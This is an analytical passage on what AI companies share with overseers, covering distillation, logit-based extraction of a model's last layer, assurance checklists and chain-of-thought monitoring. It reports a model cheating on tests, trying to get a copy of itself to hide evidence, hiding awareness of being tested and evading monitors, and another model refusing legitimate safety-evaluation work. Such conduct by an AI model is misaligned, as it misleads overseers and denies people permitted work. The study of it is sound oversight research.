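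The matrix summarizes expert opinion. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, some of them from AI companies. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which supported the project, is one of the companies that would have to grant the access, so it might prefer the risks to look large, though Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions. They call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose so few incidents.

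Most of their real examples did not involve evaluators. One that comes close is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is good evidence about the danger of letting people hold copies, but much weaker evidence about the danger of letting them use a model on the company's own machines.

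### Copying a model from its answers

Companies have to work out which of their records are safe to share, and some have misjudged how much they were giving away. Metadata, as defined earlier, does not reproduce a model, so one could protect the third premise by refusing to call a record metadata if a rival could learn too much from it. The company would still have to identify those records.

The clearest case is a model's answers, which companies sell to the public. Distillation requires only those answers. A "student" model trained on them picks up some of its "teacher" model's ability without anyone seeing the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling its Claude models through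 over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described attacks by seven Chinese developers since February, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

The raw chain of thought, the unedited text that a model writes while reasoning, is especially useful to a distiller. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep it from customers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba got around this by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Moonshot instead used the coded reference to the hidden reasoning that Claude's replies carried, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into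 text.

OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover reasoning its models had produced in response to an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. These figures are internal to OpenAI and apply only to the attacks it tried.

A student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic also reports, based on its own experiments, that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts it trains on contain little about either. If so, a company can't make a large collection of transcripts safe just by removing the ones on dangerous subjects.

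The accusations come from companies with a commercial interest in making them. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make similar claims about six developers, including Alibaba, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, which also notes that nobody has independently published logs or training data to support the latest allegations, which concern Astra. How much distillation contributed to the Chinese models remains uncertain, but the technique is well established.

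For overseers, the important variable is the number of outputs disclosed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student model's capabilities depend in part on how many outputs its developer obtains. An incident report with 50 raw chains of thought in an appendix would contain about one three-millionth as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and it is hard to see how anyone could train a useful imitation on so few. An archive of all the company's test transcripts could be enough, since Anthropic found that distillers can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The risk of distillation is therefore a good reason not to email a safety researcher the archive, but it does not justify refusing her a few dozen transcripts.

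### What output probabilities gave away

In a subtler leak, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a model from some of the probabilities it gave to possible next words. Customers could see these probabilities, which is a form of grey-box access.

The attack exploits the last step of a language model. By then, the model has computed a list of h numbers, g, from the prompt. It converts this list into a score for each of the l words and word fragments in its vocabulary by multiplying g by a matrix W with l rows and h columns, so the scores are z = Wg. The vocabulary is much larger than the list. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000, so the 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, no matter how varied the prompts are.

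Suppose an attacker sends n random prompts and makes each resulting list of scores a column of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the model's internal lists, and the rank of Q (its number of independent columns) cannot exceed h, the model's width. Each prompt normally adds an independent column until there are h of them. Every later column is a combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find h by noting where the rank stops growing.

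In practice, rounding errors obscure the rank of Q. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a true width of 2,048, this method gave a width of 2,047. The same calculation also yields the last layer in the form WG, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix, so the attacker has the layer's contents but not in their original coordinates.

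Carlini and colleagues knew of no company that gave customers the full list of scores, but OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of the five most likely words and let customers raise or lower the score of any word. The researchers raised four words at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference word, and worked out each one's original score relative to the reference. They could reconstruct the full list by repeating this for the whole vocabulary.

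Finding the width of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) cost only about $1, and extracting its last layer cost about $4. For babbage, with a width of 2,048, the costs were about $2 and $12. Finding the width of a version of GPT-3.5 cost $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting its last layer would cost around $2,000, but they did not do so. OpenAI, which had approved the experiments, confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the one for GPT-3.5.

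The attack did limited damage because it recovers only one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others and no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But a model's width often goes with its total size, which OpenAI had chosen to keep secret. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

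OpenAI was therefore declining to publish facts of this kind while selling access to a feature that let a stranger calculate one of them for a dollar or two. Whether a record is safe depends on what a clever person could calculate from it, and few of the people who prepare board papers could judge that. A table of scores rounded to whole percentages is almost certainly safe, but a specialist should review a file with the model's probabilities for every word of every test answer before it leaves the company.

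### Compute figures and test results

A rival could use the figure for a model's training compute to plan, even though nobody could rebuild the model from it. Suppose the rival spent ten units of compute on a model that solves 62 of 100 hacking exercises, then learns that the company reached the same score with four. The rival now has some evidence that a method about two and a half times as efficient exists, and a good reason to look for it or hire someone who knows it, though it still doesn't know what the method is. It needed both compute figures to infer this, so the company has to consider what a report reveals in combination with what people outside already know.

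A breakdown of the total is more revealing. A monthly table of compute by team, which would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in the Leike case, would also show a competitor which lines of research the company was expanding and which it had abandoned. This does not strictly refute the third premise, because the competitor would learn about the company's strategy without obtaining its weights, code or methods. But it shows that a company can have a sincere reason to withhold a record even if no one could use it to reproduce those assets.

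Test results can be dangerous in a more direct way, depending on how much detail they contain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) publicly reported that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This result is alarming and highly relevant to a board, but it doesn't give an attacker a flaw to exploit, whereas the test transcripts might well do so.

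The same holds for safeguards. A director can use the fact that a filter fails in 4 percent of attacks, but adding that it fails when the request is written as a translation exercise would show an attacker how to get past it. Attackers put effort into finding such details. One of the developers in Anthropic's September report sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then built a larger attack on the few that had worked. With the company's own log of successful attacks on its safeguards, the developer would not have needed to search. Incident logs can contain similar details, and the public report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has redactions.

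Most of these problems disappear if the company reports at the right level of detail. A board can usually decide from a threshold, a score and the test conditions, and the hazard is mostly in the transcripts. Only the people who have to repair the filter or check that the evaluators ran the test properly need the detail.

### Relevance against sensitivity

A company deciding what to share has to consider how sensitive an item is together with whether it could change an overseer's decision. This table sorts some examples by both:

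| | Could change a decision | Would not change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | Raw chains of thought; training methods that affect monitoring; unrepaired security gaps; the next planned increase in compute | The file of weights; code that makes training cheaper; passwords to the training servers |
| **Not very sensitive** | Overall test scores with their conditions; whether a model passed its safety review; unresolved objections from safety staff | Scores on trivia quizzes; the examples chosen for launch day; the programming language of the test scripts |

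The weights are in the right-hand column because an overseer learns nothing by reading them, although a safety researcher may need to run experiments on them.

A company can share relevant items that are not very sensitive and withhold sensitive ones that would not change a decision. The separation argument is in doubt only for items that are both relevant and sensitive. For each of these, its defenders have to show that the company can produce a record that keeps what matters to the decision and omits what would help a thief or a rival. This works better for some items than for others.

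A company can easily report its security gaps to the board without revealing where they are. A board setting a budget needs to know, for example, that eleven serious weaknesses remain and that repairing them will take five months and a certain amount of money. It doesn't need to know which servers have them, which is the information an attacker wants.

A planned increase in compute is harder to separate into what directors need and what competitors want. Directors should hear of it early enough to demand extra tests, and "about four times the last run, starting in March" would be enough for them. That is also most of what a rival wants to know, and making the figure vaguer makes it less useful to both. It is sensible to tell the directors anyway, since they owe the company confidentiality and the plan will matter less to competitors once the model is out. But the company would then be trusting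 particular people with a sensitive fact, which it wouldn't have to do if the separation argument held here.

Overseers want raw chains of thought for much the same reason that distillers do. If a model reasons its way to deceiving a user and then writes a polite reply, the evidence is in the reasoning. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. That finding gives a director enough to act on, but a safety researcher studying how the evasion worked has to read the reasoning itself, because a summary might omit the passage she needs. A modest sample is of little use for distillation, so the case for keeping it from her is weak unless it contains something dangerous in itself, such as a working exploit.

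Training methods that affect monitoring are probably the most difficult case. Suppose the company penalized a model during training whenever a monitor flagged something in its chain of thought. The model might have learned to behave better, or it might have learned to leave out the incriminating parts, and the monitor's record would look equally clean either way. An overseer who relies on that record needs to know whether the training included such a penalty. The full training recipe would tell her, but it would also reveal much that is valuable to a rival. A yes-or-no answer would reveal very little to a rival, and it would be enough for the overseer if she knew to ask the question and had good grounds for believing the answer.

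## Statements about secrets in place of the secrets

A safety researcher can ask whether a company penalized its model for anything in its chain of thought, and get an answer without seeing the training recipe. Such an answer is an assurance statement, which is a developer's specific claim about a secret fact, given to an assessor in place of the underlying evidence. The fourth premise of the separation argument is that overseers can rely on the metadata they receive. Assurance statements are a hard test of that premise because overseers can't look up the facts themselves.

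The assessor writes down what would have to be true for her evidence to support the conclusion she wants to draw. Suppose she gives a model some difficult tasks, reads its reasoning, finds no sign that it is holding back, and concludes that it is too weak to be dangerous. This conclusion assumes that the model does its reasoning where she can read it, that nobody trained it to leave out the incriminating parts, and that the version she tested is as capable as the one the company's staff use. She sends these assumptions to the developer, who confirms or declines to confirm each one and adds a short explanation. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues generally for stating such assumptions openly, since any argument that a model is safe because it passed its tests depends on many of them.

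### METR's checklist for GPT-5

METR introduced an "assurance checklist" of this kind when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that the test scores and monitoring results were not misleading. The monitoring evidence depends on those answers because OpenAI's training could have taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning.

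METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers but withheld the rest of the exchange. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the public version left out additional details and the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

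Later that month METR began a review for Anthropic and sent it a similar checklist. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist's assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. The left column of this table paraphrases the assumptions. The right column shows how a false answer would probably affect a conclusion that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

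| What the developer has to confirm | If it were false |
|---|---|
| No training has quietly reduced the model's ability at autonomous work or AI research | Scores would understate what the model could do once someone restored the ability |
| The model has no surprising features that METR hasn't heard about, such as a notepad shared by many copies | METR would have assessed a weaker system than the real one |
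| The model does not do enough computation between one visible word and the next to reason about complex matters | The model could plan out of sight, and a clean chain of thought would prove little |
| There is no known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear or innocent | The monitoring results would lose most of their value |
| Nobody saw the model sandbag (perform below its ability on a test) at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it | Low scores could be deliberate |
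| There is no other known reason for the test results to be especially misleading | METR would have to discount the affected tests or run them again |
| The developer has shared everything researchers would consider essential for setting an upper limit on dangerous abilities | The limit could be too low |
| METR had enough access and information to get performance close to the best the developer has seen | The scores would show a minimum, not a maximum |
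| The model has no known abilities that need tools or settings METR lacked | METR would have missed those abilities altogether |
| METR could read the raw chain of thought and not a summary | The summary might have omitted the evidence |

A false answer would weaken the case that the model is safe, but it would not show that the model is dangerous. METR would have to test again or say that it couldn't set a limit.

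An assessor can often tell from the text she receives whether she is reading a model's raw reasoning or a summary. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* confirms that several outside organizations have had direct access to its models' chains of thought. But she can't check the first assumption just by asking the model questions, because a model that has lost an ability may fail in the same way as one that never had it.

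The developer has to confirm all four parts of the assumption about misleading reasoning: (1) the model's chain of thought comes only from its initial training and from rewards for results, (2) nobody directly optimized the chain of thought to be understandable or to win human approval, (3) the model was not penalized for reasoning about deception or other misbehavior, and (4) its reasoning has not proved less readable or less faithful than that of other models.

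The checklist's length is a strength, but it also makes an error more likely. If each of ten answers had a 98 percent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 18 percent. METR therefore asked follow-up questions when it used the checklist with Anthropic.

### What the follow-up questions uncovered

The October 2025 review examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or anyone else's. On the checklist, Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chains of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have resulted from miscommunication inside the company about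 its training methods.

The correction mattered because Anthropic had argued that a model with bad intentions would reveal them somewhere in its reasoning. METR replied that training could have taught Opus 4 not to put such intentions into words, especially if there had been pressure on the chain of thought. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. With a more capable model, the conclusion could have depended on that one answer about chain-of-thought pressure.

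The same review shows how a company can disclose a secret number to an assessor without publishing it. Anthropic gave METR its estimate of the growth in effective compute leading up to Opus 4, which helped METR judge whether the model could be dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Effective compute is the estimated computing power needed to reach a model's performance with a fixed set of methods, so it grows when methods improve as well as when training runs get larger. If a company triples its compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

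METR judged that only two pieces of redacted material affected its assessment, this estimate and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It agreed that Anthropic should keep both secret, but suggested that the public report mention that METR had received the estimate, which it now does. Anthropic explained some of the methodology, but METR could not verify the figure directly. The public therefore has to trust that Anthropic's figure is accurate and that METR was right to find it reassuring.

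In 2026 a similar disclosure weakened the developer's case. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals because it was so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, disputes this argument. Anthropic had privately told METR how the scale and training had changed, and METR thought the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's good behavior to offer much assurance about Opus 4.6. METR had to reword this point before publication to reveal less about the changes.

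That review involved more than two dozen questions and five redacted passages. In its answers, Anthropic admitted that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those. It also said that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. This reaction is sensible, but it also gives companies a reason not to admit mistakes.

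The third case is a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, then wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers.

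METR looked at the survey again in May 2026 and found that this was wrong. According to the original version of its assessment, summarized in *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic itself had supplied this information, and METR expected the company to correct the report.

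The other fifteen answers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so Anthropic could have reported that none of the fifteen believed it even if they had all put the chance at 40 percent. The form also introduced the question as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see", and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without serious incident, and it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

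### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

METR next tried a similar process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also answered questions about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

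METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This improved on METR's reviews of Anthropic earlier in the year, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely but did not.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

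Assurance statements supported part of that conclusion. METR thought monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably work, partly because the companies said their best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR could check this indirectly by testing models with their reasoning turned off. If the models had done nearly as well on hard problems, the companies' account would have looked doubtful. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. There is no similarly simple test of that claim, so METR relied more on the companies' word.

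The companies also had some influence over what the public learned. They could redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR noted this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without public mention. Readers know of four participants, but they would not have heard of a fifth that left after seeing an embarrassing private report. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

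METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Because a company could refuse access next time, METR has some reason to soften its criticism. The pilot is still better evidence than four companies' separate accounts of themselves, because METR tested the models and chose what to ask.

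### How a true statement can mislead

All the errors in these cases could occur without anyone lying, and wording is one cause. A developer could truthfully confirm that it had not "directly" optimized a chain of thought for human approval if it had rewarded only polished final answers and the habit had spread to the reasoning, or if the approval came from an AI grader instead of a person. The assurance that companies did not "intentionally" train reasoning to look legible does not cover pressure applied by mistake. An assessor can close some of these gaps by asking about effects as well as intentions, for example "Did any reward, from any source, depend on the content of the chain of thought?"

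Often the person answering doesn't know. Anthropic's evaluations gave its models unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites, and the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August. Before that review, an employee could honestly have told an assessor that there were no known incidents of this kind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same document for security specialists, notes that the cyber incidents behind a higher risk rating all happened where Anthropic monitored only 0.2 percent of activity. A random sample of that size would miss a given event 499 times out of 500.

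As with an incident log, the assessor also needs to know how hard the developer looked for problems. METR's checklist has the developer confirm that it ran monitoring that should have detected any sandbagging. A similar confirmation would improve most of the other answers.

Statements can also go out of date. A developer might confirm in March that it put no pressure on a model's reasoning, train the model further in April, and release it in May without having said anything false. The developer should state which version of the model its answer covers and have a duty to tell the assessor if the answer stops being true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, commits the company to keeping the safeguards described in a risk report or reporting noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. Those reports come out every three to six months and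 can describe the situation as it was 30 days before publication, so a reader may be relying on a description that is almost seven months old.

Omission is the hardest problem to fix, because assessors can't ask about something they haven't thought of. METR's list includes a catch-all item on whether the developer has withheld anything researchers would consider essential, but it helps only if someone at the company recognizes that a fact is essential and is willing to mention it.

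One way the company could make false or careless answers less likely is to tell the assessor who is behind each answer, ideally the engineer who ran the training and not a manager who asked around. The assessor can then ask her how she knows. Asking this on the first day might have exposed the miscommunication about the "negligible" pressure.

Interviews with other staff provide a second source. METR asked to speak to Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not repeat them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of the October 2025 review, METR had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is sound, but one person's recollection is a weak check on the company's answers.

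METR also asked Anthropic to make the checklist available to its employees. Anyone who had worked on the training could then notice a false answer. Compartmentalization weakens this safeguard, because employees outside a project can't contradict a false statement about it, and those on the project may all report to the person who made the statement.

An assessor can also read a sample of the underlying documents. Suppose 5 percent of a model's training tasks included a penalty on its reasoning. If she reads 60 tasks chosen at random, she has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with the penalty. If only one task in 1,000 had it, her chance would be about 6 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to test claims about common practice, but it can't reliably rule out rare exceptions. She also has to choose the sample herself from a complete list. Reading 60 tasks exposes some of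 the training method, but far less than the whole recipe.

Penalties give companies a reason to check before they answer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That seems fair, but it means the law would probably not cover an honestly mistaken answer like "negligible". An assessor can impose a milder penalty by publicly reporting that a developer had to correct an answer, as METR did.

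The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that overseers can trust a record without checking it. It is more plausible if it means only that they can rely on a record after questioning the people responsible for it and sampling the evidence, but overseers who do that are no longer working from metadata alone.

### Boards and unredacted reports

Directors have the same problem with their own management. When Altman told Murati that the lawyers had cleared a model to skip its safety review, he was assuring her about advice she had not seen. Boards hear many such assurances, and most directors lack the technical knowledge to spot a suspicious one. Few would think to ask, for example, whether training had put pressure on a model's chain of thought.

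On the other hand, a director has powers that METR lacks. She can demand records that an outside assessor can only request. The board can also send internal auditors to look at the evidence, and it can dismiss an executive who misleads it. Directors could also use METR's method, even if they couldn't identify the assumptions behind a release themselves. Before approving the release, the board could ask management to list the assumptions behind its recommendation, who confirmed each one, and what would change if that assumption were wrong.

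Under Anthropic's current policy, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. The public version can leave out trade secrets and anything people could use to cause harm, but Anthropic says it will disclose each redaction.

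The board normally receives the report after management has approved it. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

Outside reviewers would receive nearly everything, since the policy allows redactions for them only where needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. But the policy requires a review only if a report covers a model that meets Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions are serious enough to prevent an outside researcher from judging its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases. The trust had not used this power for the August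 report, as thezvi noted. He said that in the trust's position, he would use it next time.

The public version of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all use of its agents and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. According to the report, only the unredacted version describes the specific weaknesses, because Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. A director can learn from the public version that the monitoring needs work, but someone has to read the details to judge whether "simple" is accurate and whether the repairs are adequate.

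At Anthropic, 200 or more employees have the full text, and any of them can anonymously report a breach of the policy. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Sharing the text this widely makes it harder for management to give the board a false account, but it also gives a thief more people to target.

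## When judging a risk requires working with the model

The second premise of the separation argument is that every fact that could change a decision is in a record the company has or could make. In most of the cases so far, somebody at the company already knew the missing fact and only had to write it down. But some facts are unknown to everyone until someone experiments on the model. For example, nobody knows how well a model can hack without its refusals until somebody removes them and tests it. How useful the result is depends on what the tester was able to do.

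### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) started much of the debate about access by arguing that rigorous audits require more than querying a model and seeing its outputs. As far as the public knew at the time, outside assessors could only query the leading models and read some summary documents. Some companies had lobbied to limit access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

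Black-box testing can show that a model fails but can't prove that it never will, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A tester with white-box access can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to guide her search for prompts that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had developed this way on an open model and then tried on the closed ones. She can also train the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so it can reveal abilities that someone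 who stole the model could also recover.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only look for pandering in the model's answers, but white-box access lets her check whether its internal state differs between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If she can't train a classifier to tell the two states apart, the model is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently, though a better classifier might find a difference that hers missed.

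Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box information, partly because knowing about shortcuts taken during development helps auditors decide where to look for problems. They think auditors could get nearly all of these benefits while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Casper and colleagues make a good case that deeper access allows more kinds of test, but they don't measure how much more an auditor would find. Their paper surveys earlier research and does not compare auditors who had different access to the same model. Many of its clearest examples come from image recognition, and the researchers concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

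The access an assessor needs also depends on her question. This table gives the least access that seems likely to produce a useful answer for each question. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

| Question | Access | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the released product comply with harmful requests? | Outputs | Customers receive only outputs |
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs, in large numbers | The difference is in the outputs |
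| Did the model behave well because it recognized a test? | Raw chain of thought, and perhaps activations | The answer can be the same either way |
| What could someone do with the model after getting past its safeguards? | A version without safeguards | A refusal hides what the model is able to do |
| Is the model sandbagging, or could a thief restore an ability that training suppressed? | Fine-tuning | The model may look as though it lacks the ability |
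| Did the developer report the model's real response? | Activations | A dishonest developer can choose a plausible output |
| Does the model have an objective that its developer did not intend? | Disputed: varied prompts, training data or activations | The model may conceal the objective when asked |

### What the reasoning adds to the answers

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows how a model's reasoning can change what a good score means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo indicated to the model that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still scored 100 percent on two versions of one task and 99.6 percent on another, so it did not seem to be sandbagging.

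Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52 percent of the samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment, compared with none in the counterfactual samples. A model that suspects a test of its honesty has a reason to be honest until the test is over, which weakens the scores as evidence. They are still some evidence, because the model also answered correctly in nearly all of the other 48 percent, though it may have had suspicions there that it did not write down.

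### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI let METR see the raw chain of thought and use both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up the model for agent tasks and updated its answers to key claims from METR's earlier questionnaire.

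METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that it completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

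| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A director who received only "11.3 hours" would have known the result of METR's standard calculation but would have had little idea how uncertain METR was about it.

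The additional access helped with other questions. METR could see the model reasoning about the test environment and its own situation, which a table of scores would not have shown. The railfree version let METR test what the model could do when it did not refuse. METR's summary gives no separate results for that version, so it isn't clear how much the safeguards affected the scores.

METR's own experiment did not produce a usable number, but METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this largely on metadata, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress.

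METR could not find out whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model that was better at hiding its misbehavior. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it about incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so visible, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. That inference depends on OpenAI not having trained against the chain of thought.

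A later model that cheated much less could be more worrying, because METR would not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional evaluation before release could not settle this, because doing so would take "deep access to internal systems". It didn't say which systems, but an assessor would presumably want to see how the misbehavior declined during training and which monitors were running at the time.

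As a condition of access, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Suspicions a model does not write down

An assessor who reads a model's chain of thought can tell that the model suspects a test only if it puts the suspicion into words. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. The rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Someone who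 read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, when it was probably more aware.

The problem has continued in later models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the technical report accompanying the model), Anthropic reported that the model had significant awareness of being tested and did not always verbalize it. Anthropic's staff can look for this awareness in the model's activations. They also reported that when Mythos 5 did something reckless for a user, its activations indicated that it recognized it was overstepping.

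Anthropic used the same kind of evidence to investigate a strange refusal by Opus 4.6. A user asked for a program that would rewrite safety tests so that models could not recognize them as tests. The model refused, partly on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations, though the purpose was to improve them. Staff wondered whether the model had made up an excuse. They found that internal features associated with harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was processing the user's message, and they found no new signs of concealment in the reply. The model seems to have sincerely mistaken the request for a harmful one, and staff could not have learned this from the refusal alone.

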